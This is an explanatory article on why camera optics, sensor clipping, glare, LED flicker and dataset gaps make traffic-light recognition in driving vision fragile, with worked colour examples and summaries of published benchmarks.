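# Robustness of driving vision to changes in colour and lighting

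## What happens to colour and light inside a driving camera?

Driving vision is the software that turns camera images into a description of the road, including where the vehicles and pedestrians are, where the road surface ends and what a traffic light shows. Self-driving cars depend on it, as do ordinary cars with automatic braking or lane warnings. Many of these vehicles also carry radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), but neither can tell red from green. Only cameras can therefore read traffic lights, as the camera maker TIER IV notes in *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*.

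Nearly all of this software consists of neural networks, programs that engineers train on large sets of labelled example images. Such a program is robust if its answers stay correct when the images change but what is on the road does not. Changes in colour and lighting make this hard. A red light stays red at noon, against a low sun and at midnight, but the values a camera records for it can differ so much that at some of those times they match a yellow or white light. Most of the causes are optical or electronic and take effect before any recognition begins.

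### From the lamp to the pixel

Light from the lamp first passes through the lens. The lens focuses most of the light from each point in the scene onto one point on the image sensor, but some scatters at the rim of the aperture and at dust and scratches, and a little more reflects back and forth between the glass surfaces. Photographers call this stray light flare. Glare is a broader term for strong light that either scatters in this way and lowers the contrast nearby, or saturates part of the sensor.

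Night is the worst case for lens flare. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2025) give the figures in *ISETHDR*, which describes their physical simulation of night driving. Headlamps, street lamps and traffic lights can be 100,000 times brighter than the dark areas beside them. A modern lens coating reflects less than 1 per cent of the light, and a stray ray has to reflect twice to reach the sensor, so any one pair of surfaces contributes less than a ten-thousandth of the lamp's intensity. A ten-thousandth is still a lot next to an area 100,000 times darker than the lamp. The same flare is present by day, but it hardly shows against a bright background.

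The sensor behind the lens is a grid of photodiodes that turn photons into electric charge. Photodiodes measure the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover the grid with tiny red, green and blue filters, usually in the Bayer pattern, which repeats two green filters, one red and one blue. Each filter blocks roughly two-thirds of the incoming photons. Each pixel then has only one of the three colour values it needs, and a dedicated chip, the image signal processor, estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels in a step called demosaicing. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, remark that two-thirds of a finished colour image is, in this sense, made up. This matters for distant traffic lights, because a lamp four pixels across covers at most sixteen photodiodes, only four of which have a red filter.

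The charge in each photodiode depends on the light falling on it multiplied by the exposure time. Photons arrive at random, so even a flawless sensor gives a noisy reading. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) gives the ratio of signal to this "shot noise" as the square root of the number of photons. Liu and colleagues estimate that in the dim parts of a night street, a typical pixel catches only a few dozen photons in a 16-millisecond exposure. Thirty-six photons give a ratio of 6, so the recorded brightness of a pedestrian's coat varies by about a sixth from pixel to pixel. With ten thousand photons, it would vary by 1 per cent. Heat also adds noise, which doubles with every 8 °C or so of warming.

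Quadrupling the exposure time doubles the signal-to-noise ratio but smears a moving object over four times the distance. It also fills the photodiodes that face bright lamps. A photodiode holds only so much charge, and once it is full, extra light no longer changes the recorded value. Later processing cannot recover the detail lost this way, which is called clipping. Liu and colleagues photographed a night road with a phone at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. A cyclist and a motorcyclist became easier to see as the exposure lengthened, until at 40 milliseconds the flare from the headlamps behind them spread and covered much of both.

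Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light that a camera can record in one image. For a single pixel, it is roughly the charge the pixel can hold divided by its electronic noise. Sensor makers state it in decibels (dB), in which each factor of ten counts as 20, so a street with a 100,000-to-1 spread needs 100 dB. *A 3.0µm-pixels and 1.5µm-pixels combined CMOS Image Sensor* (Iida, Kawamata and colleagues at Sony) describes an automotive pixel that holds 280,000 electrons with a noise of 1.4 electrons. That is a ratio of 200,000 to 1, or 106 dB, which is above the 100 dB that street needs. However, this pixel has no colour filter, and a wide range in brightness does not guarantee a wide range in colour. The smaller pixels on the same chip, which include the red and green ones, hold as few as 9,400 electrons with the same noise, or about 77 dB.

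The image signal processor then changes the values again. White balance estimates the colour of the prevailing light and divides it out, channel by channel, so that a grey wall looks grey under both blue sky and orange street lamps. A colour correction converts the sensor's own red, green and blue to standard ones. Last comes tone mapping, which squeezes the 10 to 14 bits per value that the sensor delivers into the 8 bits that common detectors accept; it usually includes a "gamma" curve that brightens the darker values. *The Causal Chambers* (2024), a paper on laboratory devices for testing AI methods, has a compact formula for the part of this chain before tone mapping:

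recorded colour = min(1, *e* · *W* · *S* · light)

Here *S* is the sensor's response to each colour of light, *W* is the white balance and *e* is the exposure. The "min" represents clipping, which sets any channel that would exceed 1 to 1.

### How a red lamp turns yellow

To see what that cut-off does to colour it helps to leave red, green and blue for another description of the same pixel. The HSV colour space uses hue, saturation and value. Value (V) is the largest of the three channels. Saturation (S) is the gap between the largest and the smallest channel, divided by the largest, so that greys score 0 and pure colours 1. Hue (H) is an angle on a colour wheel with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. When red is the largest channel and green is at least as large as blue,

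H = 60° × (green − blue) / (largest − smallest).

Programmers like HSV for traffic lights because hue should stay the same when a lamp only gets brighter, since doubling all three channels does not change the ratio between them. *Hue-Correction Scheme Considering Non-Linear Camera Response for Multi-Exposure Image Fusion* (2020) explains that hue can still change because it depends only on this ratio, which both clipping and tone curves alter.

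In this example, which uses invented numbers, a red lamp sends the sensor linear values of 4.0 in red, 0.9 in green and 0.3 in blue, and the sensor clips at 1. Clipping reduces the red value to 1 and leaves green and blue unchanged, which shifts the hue from about 10° to about 51°, most of the way to yellow. The table shows the same lamp at other exposures.

| Exposure | Light (red, green, blue) | Recorded values | Hue |
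|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.0, 0.225, 0.075 | 1.0, 0.225, 0.075 | 10°, red |
| One half | 2.0, 0.45, 0.15 | 1, 0.45, 0.15 | 21°, orange |
| Original | 4.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 1, 0.9, 0.3 | 51°, yellow |
| Double | 8.0, 1.8, 0.6 | 1, 1, 0.6 | 60°, pale yellow |
| Four times | 16.0, 3.6, 1.2 | 1, 1, 1 | none, white |

Cutting the exposure to a quarter restores the lamp's red completely, but it also removes three-quarters of the photons from everything else. The pedestrian's coat that gave 36 photons now gives 9, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. A single exposure cannot capture both the lamp and the coat well, which causes much of the trouble with traffic lights at night.

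Clipping causes the largest colour error in this example. A standard gamma curve (each value raised to the power 1/2.2) also shifts the hue, moving even the correctly exposed lamp from 10° to about 17°. A white balance that halved the red channel relative to the other two would move it to about 21°. Shifts of that size are a problem for a program with fixed colour limits, such as the one that labels traffic-light states in *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes.

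One remedy is to take the colour from the glow around the lamp, which has the same spectrum at a lower intensity. *Citizen Science to Assess Light Pollution with Mobile Phones* (2022) did this with phone pictures of street lamps, whose centres were often clipped, and extracted the right colour from 79.4 per cent of 1,389 photographs. A distant traffic light has far fewer pixels of glow around it than a street lamp at which someone has pointed a phone.

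Taking two exposures is the more common solution. A*STAR's *Helping driverless cars see red (and green and amber)* (2019) describes a camera that records a bright and a dark image together. Little besides lamps shows up in the dark image, so the software can discard red jackets and road signs early. The system's accuracy averaged over 96 per cent, but its developers, Jian-Gang Wang and Lu-Bing Zhou, had not yet tested it in low light. Some manufacturers capture both exposures within every pixel. Each "split pixel" has a large photodetector for the shadows and a small one for the highlights, and the processor switches to the small one wherever the large one has clipped. In one design, the small photodetector is a hundred times less sensitive than the large one.

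### Lamps that go dark between frames

Modern traffic lights, tail lamps and electronic signs use light-emitting diodes (LEDs). Many LEDs are switched on and off rapidly, and their brightness is set by the share of time they are on, a technique called pulse-width modulation. Above about 90 pulses a second, people see a constant light. A camera's short exposure, however, may fall entirely between pulses, so the image shows a traffic light with no lamp lit.

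Suppose a lamp pulses 90 times a second and is on for a tenth of each cycle. Each cycle then lasts 11.1 milliseconds and each pulse 1.1. A 5-millisecond exposure at a random moment catches at least part of a pulse about 55 per cent of the time. A 1-millisecond exposure, which is plausible in bright sun, does so about 19 per cent of the time. Most sensors also read out row by row, each row slightly later than the one above, so a pulse may light some rows of the lamp's image and miss others.

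Old mains-powered lamps all pulsed in step with a 50 or 60 Hz supply, so camera makers could easily prevent flicker by matching the exposure to it. Vehicle and road LEDs have no such common frequency, as Sumner (2020) explains in *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal*. In *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics*, Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021) show how a tiny difference in frequency affects a camera that takes 30 frames a second. A lamp at 180.0 Hz completes exactly six cycles per frame and looks steady, but one at 180.5 Hz drifts against the frames and appears to brighten and fade once every two seconds. They suggest this is slow enough to resemble a turn signal.

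The standard countermeasure to flicker is an exposure at least as long as one pulse cycle, or about 11 milliseconds at 90 Hz. Wittpahl and colleagues compared exposures of 5 and 11 milliseconds in a simulation of 24 combinations of pulse frequency, on-time and exposure, and the longer exposure gave less flicker and a better chance of telling the lamp from its background. In daylight, however, 11 milliseconds is a very long exposure, and Iida and colleagues note that stretching the exposure to catch the pulses tends to saturate the pixel and lose its colour. Their chip therefore includes pixels under a grey filter, which have a twentieth of the sensitivity of the clear ones and stay below saturation for 11 milliseconds in front of a bright LED. These grey-filtered pixels can show that a lamp is on, but its colour has to come from the neighbouring colour-filtered pixels.

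Innocent and colleagues at onsemi get 110 dB of dynamic range from a single exposure by letting surplus charge overflow into a large capacitor, and up to 150 dB by adding a second, shorter exposure. They consider 110 dB sufficient for almost all cases. Jamdar (2026), in *ISET-LFM*, still calls LED flicker persistent and notes that split-pixel designs reduce it but add motion blur. Manufacturers now have a shared way to measure these faults, because the engineering standards body IEEE (2025) has published a standard on automotive image quality that covers flare, flicker, noise and dynamic range.

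### What the software outputs, and how to score it

Three tasks recur in research on driving vision. Detection takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "traffic light" and a confidence between 0 and 1. State classification takes an image of one traffic light, usually a small crop around it, and labels it red, yellow, green or off. Pixel labelling, or semantic segmentation, assigns every pixel a class such as road, pavement, sky or person.

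For the first two, the basic scores are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. If a test set contains five red lights and a detector reports four, of which three are real, its precision is 3/4, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 3/5, or 60 per cent. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of driving datasets, notes that precision is most informative when false alarms are harmful, and recall when misses are. If a classifier called the clipped red lamp from the earlier example yellow, the error would lower both the recall for red and the precision for yellow.

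Both numbers depend on how confident a detection must be before it counts, but average precision doesn't require choosing a threshold. If the four reports, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the detector finds its first red light at a precision of 100 per cent, its second at 100 per cent and its third at 75 per cent (three right out of four). It never finds the other two, which count as zero. Each light is a fifth of the total, so the average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve, is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5, or 55 per cent. If the same detector has an average precision of 25 per cent on green lights, its mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is 40 per cent. A box counts as right only if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by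 the area they cover together, and "mAP50" requires at least 50 per cent.

Pixel labelling uses the same fraction directly. Suppose an image has 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian. A model labels 6 of the pedestrian pixels correctly, labels the other 4 as road, and wrongly marks 2 road pixels as pedestrian. For the pedestrian, the intersection is 6 and the union is 12, which gives 50 per cent. For the road, the intersection is 88 and the union is 94, which gives about 94 per cent. The mean intersection over union (mIoU) is about 72 per cent, although 94 of the 100 pixels are right. Averaging over classes stops the large, easy road surface from dominating the score.

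Easy scenes can outweigh hard ones in an average detection score. In the 2024 preprint of their night-driving work, Liu, Shah and Wandell tested the split-pixel sensor on a collection of simulated scenes. The average score for cars stayed at 0.39, and the score for people rose only from 0.224 to 0.244. But at the mouth of a tunnel, or with a motorcyclist in front of headlamps, the sensor kept detail that the ordinary sensor lost, and Liu and colleagues warn that an average over any collection can hide such cases. None of the scores above weighs errors by their consequences, so mistaking red for green counts no more than mistaking green for red.

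### Domain shift

Engineers train a model on one collection of images, the source data, and then use it on images from the setting where it must operate, the target data. A difference between the two is called domain shift. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, a high test score is a poor guide to how the model will perform after such a shift.

"Changes in colour and lighting" covers several different kinds of change. A change of lighting alters only the light and leaves the street and everything on it in place. Liu and colleagues simulated this by rendering each street four times, lit only by the sky, only by headlamps, only by street lamps and only by the remaining lamps. Because light from separate sources adds up, a weighted sum of the four images shows the same street at any hour, with every car and pedestrian in the same place. If a detector finds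 a cyclist in the noon version but misses the same cyclist at night, the cause can only be the light and what the camera did with it.

Changing the camera alters the lens, the sensor or the processing, even if the street and the light stay the same. The change is easy to overlook because two cameras may produce pictures that look equally good to a person. Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, point out that engineers generally tune image processors for human eyes and by personal judgement, so the result depends on who did the tuning. How much this harms recognition is less settled. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) found that changing the gamma curve, or leaving out the processing altogether, had no significant effect on daytime car detection, even though the pictures looked extremely different. Earlier work had found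 an effect, but with networks already trained on ordinary colour images. The most likely explanation is that a network can learn to work with almost any consistent processing, and that the harm comes from changing the processing after training. Neither result is strong evidence about traffic lights, whose meaning depends on colour.

Signal housings, vehicles, plants and road markings look different from place to place. Street layout affects where things are, such as whether the signals hang over the junction or stand on posts beside it, and how many of them face the driver at once. A model may have learned to look for lamps in one part of the image and so fail on a new layout, even in perfect light.

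Real datasets seldom change one factor at a time. If a model scores 60 per cent on daytime images from one city and 40 per cent on night images from another, taken with a different camera, nobody can tell how much of the 20-point drop is due to darkness. Even footage from one car on one street does not fully isolate the effect of lighting, because the camera's automatic exposure and white balance adjust as the sun goes down, and traffic differs between noon and midnight.

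## How does a car tell red, yellow and green apart?

Naming the colour of a lamp is one of four steps. The software finds the traffic lights in the image, classifies the state of each one, works out which apply to the car's lane, and passes the result to the planner, the program that decides when the car brakes. Some systems find and classify the lights with a single neural network, while others classify them with a second network or a simple colour rule. *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 40 published systems, but many were tested only on private images, so nobody can rank the designs by their scores.

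### Finding the lights

Most traffic lights in a driving image are tiny, often less than ten pixels wide. A typical detector spreads a grid of candidate boxes over the image and, for each one, outputs a confidence that it holds a traffic light and a correction to its position. In *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection*, Müller and Dietmayer (2018) calculated that neighbouring boxes can be no more than 1.7 pixels apart to guarantee a 50 per cent overlap with a light five pixels wide. They added extra boxes within each grid cell because the boxes in the late layers of their network, which carry the richest information about objects, were 8 to 32 pixels apart.

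Finding a light also takes different information from naming its colour. Without its surroundings, a distant red signal can look the same as a car's rear lamp, whereas the colour is in the lamp's own pixels. Müller and Dietmayer first had their network choose between background, off, red, yellow and green in one step, and detection became markedly worse. They suspect that the network divided its confidence among the states. For example, if it rates a box 30 per cent red, 30 per cent yellow and 40 per cent background, it chooses background, even though it gives a traffic light a 60 per cent chance overall. Giving the state its own output, separate from detection, avoided the problem.

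*A Deep Learning Approach to Traffic Lights* (Behrendt, Novak and Botros, 2017), from the car-parts maker Bosch, separates finding a light from identifying its state. The detector only finds lights. A small second network then classifies the state of each light from a crop 64 pixels square, with about 22 pixels of surroundings on either side. This network labelled 99.24 per cent of its validation crops correctly, but those crops were taken around hand-drawn boxes, which are more accurate than the detector's. A tracker uses the car's motion to predict where each light will appear next, so the system can follow a light through frames where the detector misses it.

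### Colour rules

Before neural networks became the usual method, engineers built detectors that searched for traffic lights by brightness, colour and shape. *Ongoing Work on Traffic Lights* (Philipsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) reviewed four of them. One looked for spots brighter than their surroundings in a greyscale image, and another also discarded pixels outside fixed ranges of hue and saturation for red and green. Haze can shift a lamp's colour out of these ranges, and brake lights and billboards can fall inside them. The highest detection rate among the four was 93 per cent, in a test that counted a light as found if the detector caught it at least once in a whole sequence.

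Colour rules survive as a way to classify lights that something else has already found. *AnchorReasoning* uses one to label its images. A person marks the light, a segmentation model outlines it, and the rule examines the pixels inside the outline. It keeps those with a value of at least 150 out of 255, or all of them if fewer than ten are that bright, and counts how many fall within these limits:

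| State | Hue | Minimum saturation (of 255) | Minimum value (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0–50° and 320–360° | 50 | 80 |
| Yellow | 40–100° | 25 | 120 |
| Green | 100–190° | 40 | 40 |

A colour counts as present if at least ten pixels match and they make up at least 0.5 per cent of the pixels examined. The hue ranges for red and yellow overlap between 40° and 50°. The clipped red lamp from the earlier example has a hue of 51°, just outside the red range and well inside the yellow one. At half the exposure, its hue is 21°, well inside the red range.

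The dataset's developers tested the rule on 11,318 lights in three batches, and it matched the human labels for 97.81 per cent of them. Recall was at least 98 per cent for red and 97 per cent for green in every batch. The rule confused red with green in 0.40 to 1.34 per cent of cases. These figures cover only the colour step, since a person had already picked out each light.

Yellow was much worse. In the largest batch, of 5,300 lights, the rule found only 42 per cent of the yellow ones. The developers then tried looser limits for yellow. The published scores imply that the batch held about 100 yellow lights, which allows a rough conversion into counts:

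| Yellow limits | Agreement, all lights | Yellow recall | Yellow precision | Yellow lights found | Other lights called yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 98.28% | 42% | 95% | 42 | 2 |
| Intermediate | 97.02% | 69% | 41% | 69 | 100 |
| Relaxed | 73.47% | 87% | 6% | 87 | 1,350 |

The relaxed limits found 45 more yellow lights but also produced well over a thousand false yellows, most of which were red lights. Clipping would produce this error. Red lights are also so much more common than yellow ones that misreading even a modest share of them produces more false yellows than true ones. If the two colours overlap in the recorded pixels, no setting of the limits can fully separate them. The developers kept the strict rule for red and green and had people label the yellow lights.

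Overall accuracy hardly reflects poor performance on yellow lights. If 20 of 1,000 lights are yellow, a classifier that reads 8 of those (40 per cent) and 99 per cent of the others correctly has an overall accuracy of 97.8 per cent. Reading every yellow light correctly would raise that only to 99.0 per cent. If the three colours are weighted equally, the original classifier scores 79 per cent. Twenty lights are also too few to measure accuracy on yellow well, since 8 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 60 per cent.

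### What lamp position and arrows add

A standard vertical signal has red at the top and green at the bottom, so the position of the bright spot shows which lamp is lit even when clipping has turned it white, if the housing is visible. Position also helps to identify the German signal for "about to turn green", which lights red and yellow together. A neural network can learn to combine position with colour, whereas a rule based only on hue does not use position.

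The position of the lit lamp is not a reliable guide to its colour everywhere. Some signals are horizontal, and some have one, two or four lamps. Germany has two-lamp signals with no green, which stay dark until needed. On a signal four pixels wide, each lamp is three or four pixels high, so a small error in the bounding box can put the bright spot in the wrong third of the housing.

Arrow shapes show which movement a signal controls, and they take more pixels to read than colour does. In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) trained a YOLOv7 detector on German images with 20 combinations of state and arrow, which reached a mean average precision of 59 per cent. When they ignored the arrows and scored only red, yellow and green, the same detector reached 74 per cent.

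### What the training images contain

Researchers mostly rely on a few public datasets. LISA and Bosch come from the United States, and DriveU and ATLAS from Germany.

| Dataset | Recorded in | Images | Labelled lights | Classes | Yellow lights and night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | San Diego | 46,418 | 112,971 | 7 | 39% of images are from night drives |
| Bosch | San Francisco Bay Area | 13,427 | about 24,240 | 15 in training, 4 in the test | Yellow is 4.1% of training labels and 1.1% of test labels |
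| DriveU | 11 German cities | 40,979 | 232,039 (292,245 in version 2) | over 300 | Scenes from a standing car kept only if a light changes |
| ATLAS | Germany | 33,044 | 72,998 | 25 | All recorded images with yellow or red-yellow kept |

Yellow lights are scarce in driving datasets because they are brief. If yellow lasts three seconds in a 90-second cycle, a camera that records at random moments will catch it about 3 per cent of the time. The Bosch training set has 444 yellow labels but 726 for "off", mostly because Behrendt and colleagues labelled a lamp as off whenever the camera had caught its LEDs between pulses. The test set is continuous video at 15.6 frames a second, so its 154 yellow labels amount to about ten seconds of footage of a single light.

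The scarcity of yellow examples may be why scores for yellow vary so much. Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues tested six detectors on the Bosch images. Average precision for green stayed between 80 and 90 per cent, but for yellow it ranged from 42 to 88. Scarcity does not always make yellow the weakest colour, though, as all six detectors scored higher on yellow than on red or green on LISA. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of test images. Most detectors reached up to 95 per cent mAP on images held back from the original LISA and Bosch training sets, but about 65 per cent at best on the separate test images.

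A dataset with many labels can still lack variety. LISA's 112,971 labels come from 44 minutes of video showing 290 traffic lights, or about 390 labels per light. Half of the labels come from night drives, but Philipsen and colleagues set the exposure time by hand, to 1/5,000 of a second by day and 1/16 at night, to limit saturation and flicker. A car with automatic exposure will record different colours. Bosch appears to be a daytime dataset, since all the recording times listed in Dataset Ninja's *BSTLD Dataset* fall between 10:52 and 15:29. Its camera also had clear filters in place of green ones, and the official data record, *Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset*, warns that the reconstructed colours may look unusual. Colour limits tuned on such images may not suit an ordinary camera.

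The labels contain mistakes. Huang and colleagues show a round red light labelled "stop left", a red arrow with no label, and a light whose class changes from one frame to the next because annotators labelled each image separately.

Gaps in training data can lower a detector's accuracy on the road. Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues put a detector trained on DriveU into a research car in Karlsruhe, where its mAP on 600 new images was 28 per cent. Further training on 9,000 images from the test drives raised this to 95.9 per cent on the same 600 images, which came from a separate drive in a different season. The detector nearly always got the state right, so wrong colours were not the main cause of the low score. The team noticed many false alarms in places with no traffic lights, misread arrows at a distance, and arrow types that DriveU does not contain.

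In *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025) introduced the ATLAS dataset to address these problems. They recorded it with three cameras of different focal lengths, because a long lens captures distant signals well but misses those beside the stop line. They added 2,776 images of medium to heavy rain, having found none in LISA or DriveU. They also trained several versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. Trained on DriveU images alone, these scored 49 to 53 per cent mAP on the ATLAS test images. Trained on both datasets, they scored 69 to 72 per cent, and their scores on DriveU stayed about the same.

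### Which light applies to the car?

A car at a large junction may face a green arrow for one lane and a red light for another. Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)* labels a light as relevant if it applies to the car's planned route, and excludes the lights of the next junction. Few datasets label relevance. *Color Is Not Enough* (Trinci, Magistri and colleagues, 2026) describes its set of 3,000 images as the first from the United States to give the position, state and relevance of each light.

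*TLD-READY* uses the arrows painted on the road to work out which signals apply to the car's lane. These arrows are larger than the signals and usually near the middle of the image. A detector finds them, and a second model uses their type, size and position to select the ones in the car's own lane. The system then matches these to the arrows on the signals, or to a round light if no arrow fits. It also stores recent arrows in case traffic hides them. The second model was 96 per cent accurate on DriveU but performed poorly in the Karlsruhe car, although the arrow detector still worked. The second model relies on the sizes and positions of the boxes around the arrows, which change with the camera, so this was a domain shift unrelated to light.

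In *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) skip the matching and train a network to output a colour and "go" or "stop" for each of four movements: straight on, left, right and U-turn. They also count dangerous errors separately. The false-go rate is the share of "stop" movements that the model labels "go", and the false-stop rate is the share of "go" movements that it labels "stop".

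| Method | Correct "go" or "stop" | False-go rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TLD-READY*, adapted to the task | 91.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| Zou and colleagues | 93.6% | 13.7% | 4.2% |

The two methods differ by less than two percentage points in accuracy, but one makes more than twice as many false-go errors. Judging from the error rates, only about a quarter of the movements are "stop", so accuracy mostly measures performance on "go". A false-go rate of 13.7 per cent would still be alarming in a car, although it was measured on single images and includes movements the car was not about to make.

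Where a detailed map exists, the car can use it to identify the traffic lights it detects. The ATLAS system stores the position and arrow of every traffic light, and groups the lights that control the same movement. It turns each detection into a ray from the camera into the scene and measures how far the ray passes from each mapped light. It then chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total distance, and rejects any pair two metres or more apart. ATLAS matches the lights as a set because a small error in the car's estimated position can shift them all sideways, and the simpler method of pairing each detection with its nearest mapped light can then pick the wrong neighbour. The drawback is that someone has to map every junction and keep the map up to date.

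### From the light to the brakes

The ATLAS system works out the state of each light from its last nine detections, weighted by confidence, rather than from a single image. The weights fade to zero over three seconds, and the system halves a weight if the detected arrow disagrees with the map. It then picks the state with the largest total weight. For a group of lights, it applies the state of the light with the highest confidence to the whole group.

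The planner treats an unknown state as red. At yellow, it calculates whether the car can stop before the line, and drives on if it cannot. Mistaking red for yellow could therefore send a car close to the junction through a red light. The relaxed colour rule mistook red for yellow over a thousand times.

The system takes 81 milliseconds to process an image and, because it waits for several detections, another 103 on average to accept a change of state. At 50 km/h the car covers about 2.6 metres in those 184 milliseconds. The longest delay was 381 milliseconds, or 5.3 metres at the same speed, for a single light that was hard to see.

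Polley, Polley and colleagues tested the full system during 230 minutes of autonomous driving in Karlsruhe, and the safety driver never had to overrule its decisions about traffic lights. They labelled the first ten minutes by hand, frame by frame. Within 120 metres of the lights, the system was right 99.33 per cent of the time, and they attribute the errors to its delay in responding when the lights changed. It first recognised lights that were visible from afar at an average distance of 169.5 metres, which is more than the 96 metres a car needs to stop when braking gently from 50 km/h.

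The detector inside this system scored only about 72 per cent mAP. That score weights rare and common combinations of colour and arrow equally, and it includes distant lights a few pixels wide. On the road, the map supplied the arrow, and the system could combine many frames and often several lights. It made two brief errors beyond 120 metres, when a branch and a post partly hid the signal. In both cases, only one light controlled the turn, so the system could not use another to correct the mistake.

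The trial is good evidence that such a system can work, but not that it would work elsewhere, because the same car and cameras had recorded the ATLAS images. Ten minutes also include few yellow phases, and the 99.33 per cent figure covers all colours together, so it could hide a weakness on yellow, as the average for the colour rule did.

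## What do glare, darkness and occlusion do to traffic-light recognition?

Glare from a low sun washes out a traffic light's contrast and colour, darkness hides the housing around the lamp, and an obstacle such as a truck blocks the lamp's light from reaching the camera. Few researchers report traffic-light scores for each condition separately, so much of the evidence comes from altered photographs, traffic signs or other kinds of lamp.

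### Tests with altered photographs

In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered real photographs of traffic lights in 12 ways and ran four common detectors on the results. Four changes imitate weather (rain, snow, fog and lens flare) and three imitate camera faults (overexposure, underexposure and motion blur). The other five recolour, move, copy, rotate or shrink the signals.

The method checks whether a detector's answers change as they should when testers edit an image. Adding rain does not change the signal, so the detector should give the same answer before and after. If the edit turns a red light green, the correct answer becomes green. In both cases, testers can work out the correct answer from the original label, without labelling the new image by hand.

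Lu and colleagues used 36,265 images from LISA and 10,300 from Bosch, and held back a sixth of each for testing. They averaged mAP over ten overlap thresholds, from 50 to 95 per cent, which makes it much stricter than mAP50 for small objects.

| Detector | LISA, original | LISA, altered | Bosch, original | Bosch, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 61.5% | 42.2% | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| YOLOX | 62.4% | 42.6% | 22.0% | 15.6% |
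| Faster R-CNN | 45.9% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| SSD | 31.5% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 3.7% |

On average, the detectors lost 39.8 per cent of their original score. They lost 50.3 per cent with fog, 63.5 per cent with motion blur, and 63.9 per cent when vertical signals were turned horizontal or horizontal ones vertical. A rotated signal is as bright and sharp as before, so lost detail cannot explain the last figure. The training images probably contained few signals in the new orientation.

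Under the weather and camera changes, Lu and colleagues found that the detectors missed some signals, mislabelled others, and reported car tail lights as signals. They illustrate these errors but do not count them, so the study cannot show which is most common.

Lu and colleagues retrained YOLOv5 on the original training images plus a fifth of each altered training set. Its score on the altered LISA images rose from about 42 to 61 per cent, almost its score on the unaltered ones. However, the training and test images were altered by the same software with the same settings, so the detector may have learned to cope with that software's simulated fog without coping any better with real fog.

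The exposure changes are also milder than real ones. Lu and colleagues adjusted the lightness of finished pictures without changing their hue. This can fade a red lamp towards white, but it cannot turn it yellow as sensor clipping does. Darkening a daytime picture also doesn't add the noise of a real night image. Other changes were too crude. Reviewers judged 27.9 per cent of the altered LISA images unnatural, often because snow or fog hid the signal completely or because flare appeared in a night scene.

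### Glare

When the sun is low behind a signal, its light scatters in the lens and casts a bright haze over the image. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-exposed red lamp has values of 0.40 in red, 0.09 in green and 0.03 in blue, and its black housing has 0.03 in all three. The table shows the effect of adding the same amount of white light to every channel.

| Added light | Lamp (red, green, blue) | Housing | Hue | Saturation |
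|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.03 | 10° | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.90, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.53 | 10° | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1, 0.89, 0.83 | 0.83 | 21° | 17% |

In the second row the hue is still correct, but the lamp is only 1.7 times as bright as its housing in the red channel, down from 13 times. A detector that relies on that contrast may miss the signal. In the third row the red value has clipped and the saturation is below the roughly 20 per cent that the colour rule in *AnchorReasoning* requires for red, so the rule would detect no colour. Scattered light therefore tends to cause missed signals, unlike clipping of the lamp itself, which tends to change their colour.

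There are few good measurements of how glare, darkness and occlusion affect the recognition of real traffic lights, but there are some for traffic signs. For *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues collected 2,157 dashcam images of American signs in strong sun glare. The sun is a clear disc in some images, surrounded by bright cloud in others, and in others hidden by cloud that still dazzles the camera. Several detectors trained on ordinary sign images averaged 19.4 per cent mAP on the glare images. Training on glare images raised this to 39.6 per cent, and training on a mixture of ordinary and glare images raised it to 42.3 per cent.

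Even the best of these scores is low, though it is the same strict average over overlap thresholds that *TigAug* uses. The glare images come from only 33 videos, filmed around Orlando, so part of the gain may come from familiar roads and cameras. More importantly, signs do not emit light, so when the sun is behind one, the camera records its shaded side. A lit signal keeps its own brightness. *GLARE* is good evidence that detectors need glare in their training images, but it does not measure how often they miss a lit signal in glare.

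The most direct remedy for clipping is to pair a long exposure with a short one. A*STAR's traffic-light system does this and also tracks each candidate's position and size as the car moves, which helps to reject lamps whose position and size do not change as a fixed signal's would. It had better precision and sensitivity than a detector that used only bright images from a normal camera.

A short exposure can restore the colour of a clipped lamp, but it does not remove scattered light, because it dims the lamp and the scattered light by the same factor. At a quarter of the exposure, the lamp and housing in the second row of the table would have red values of about 0.23 and 0.13, and the lamp would still be only 1.7 times as bright as the housing. A very short exposure also makes LED flicker worse.

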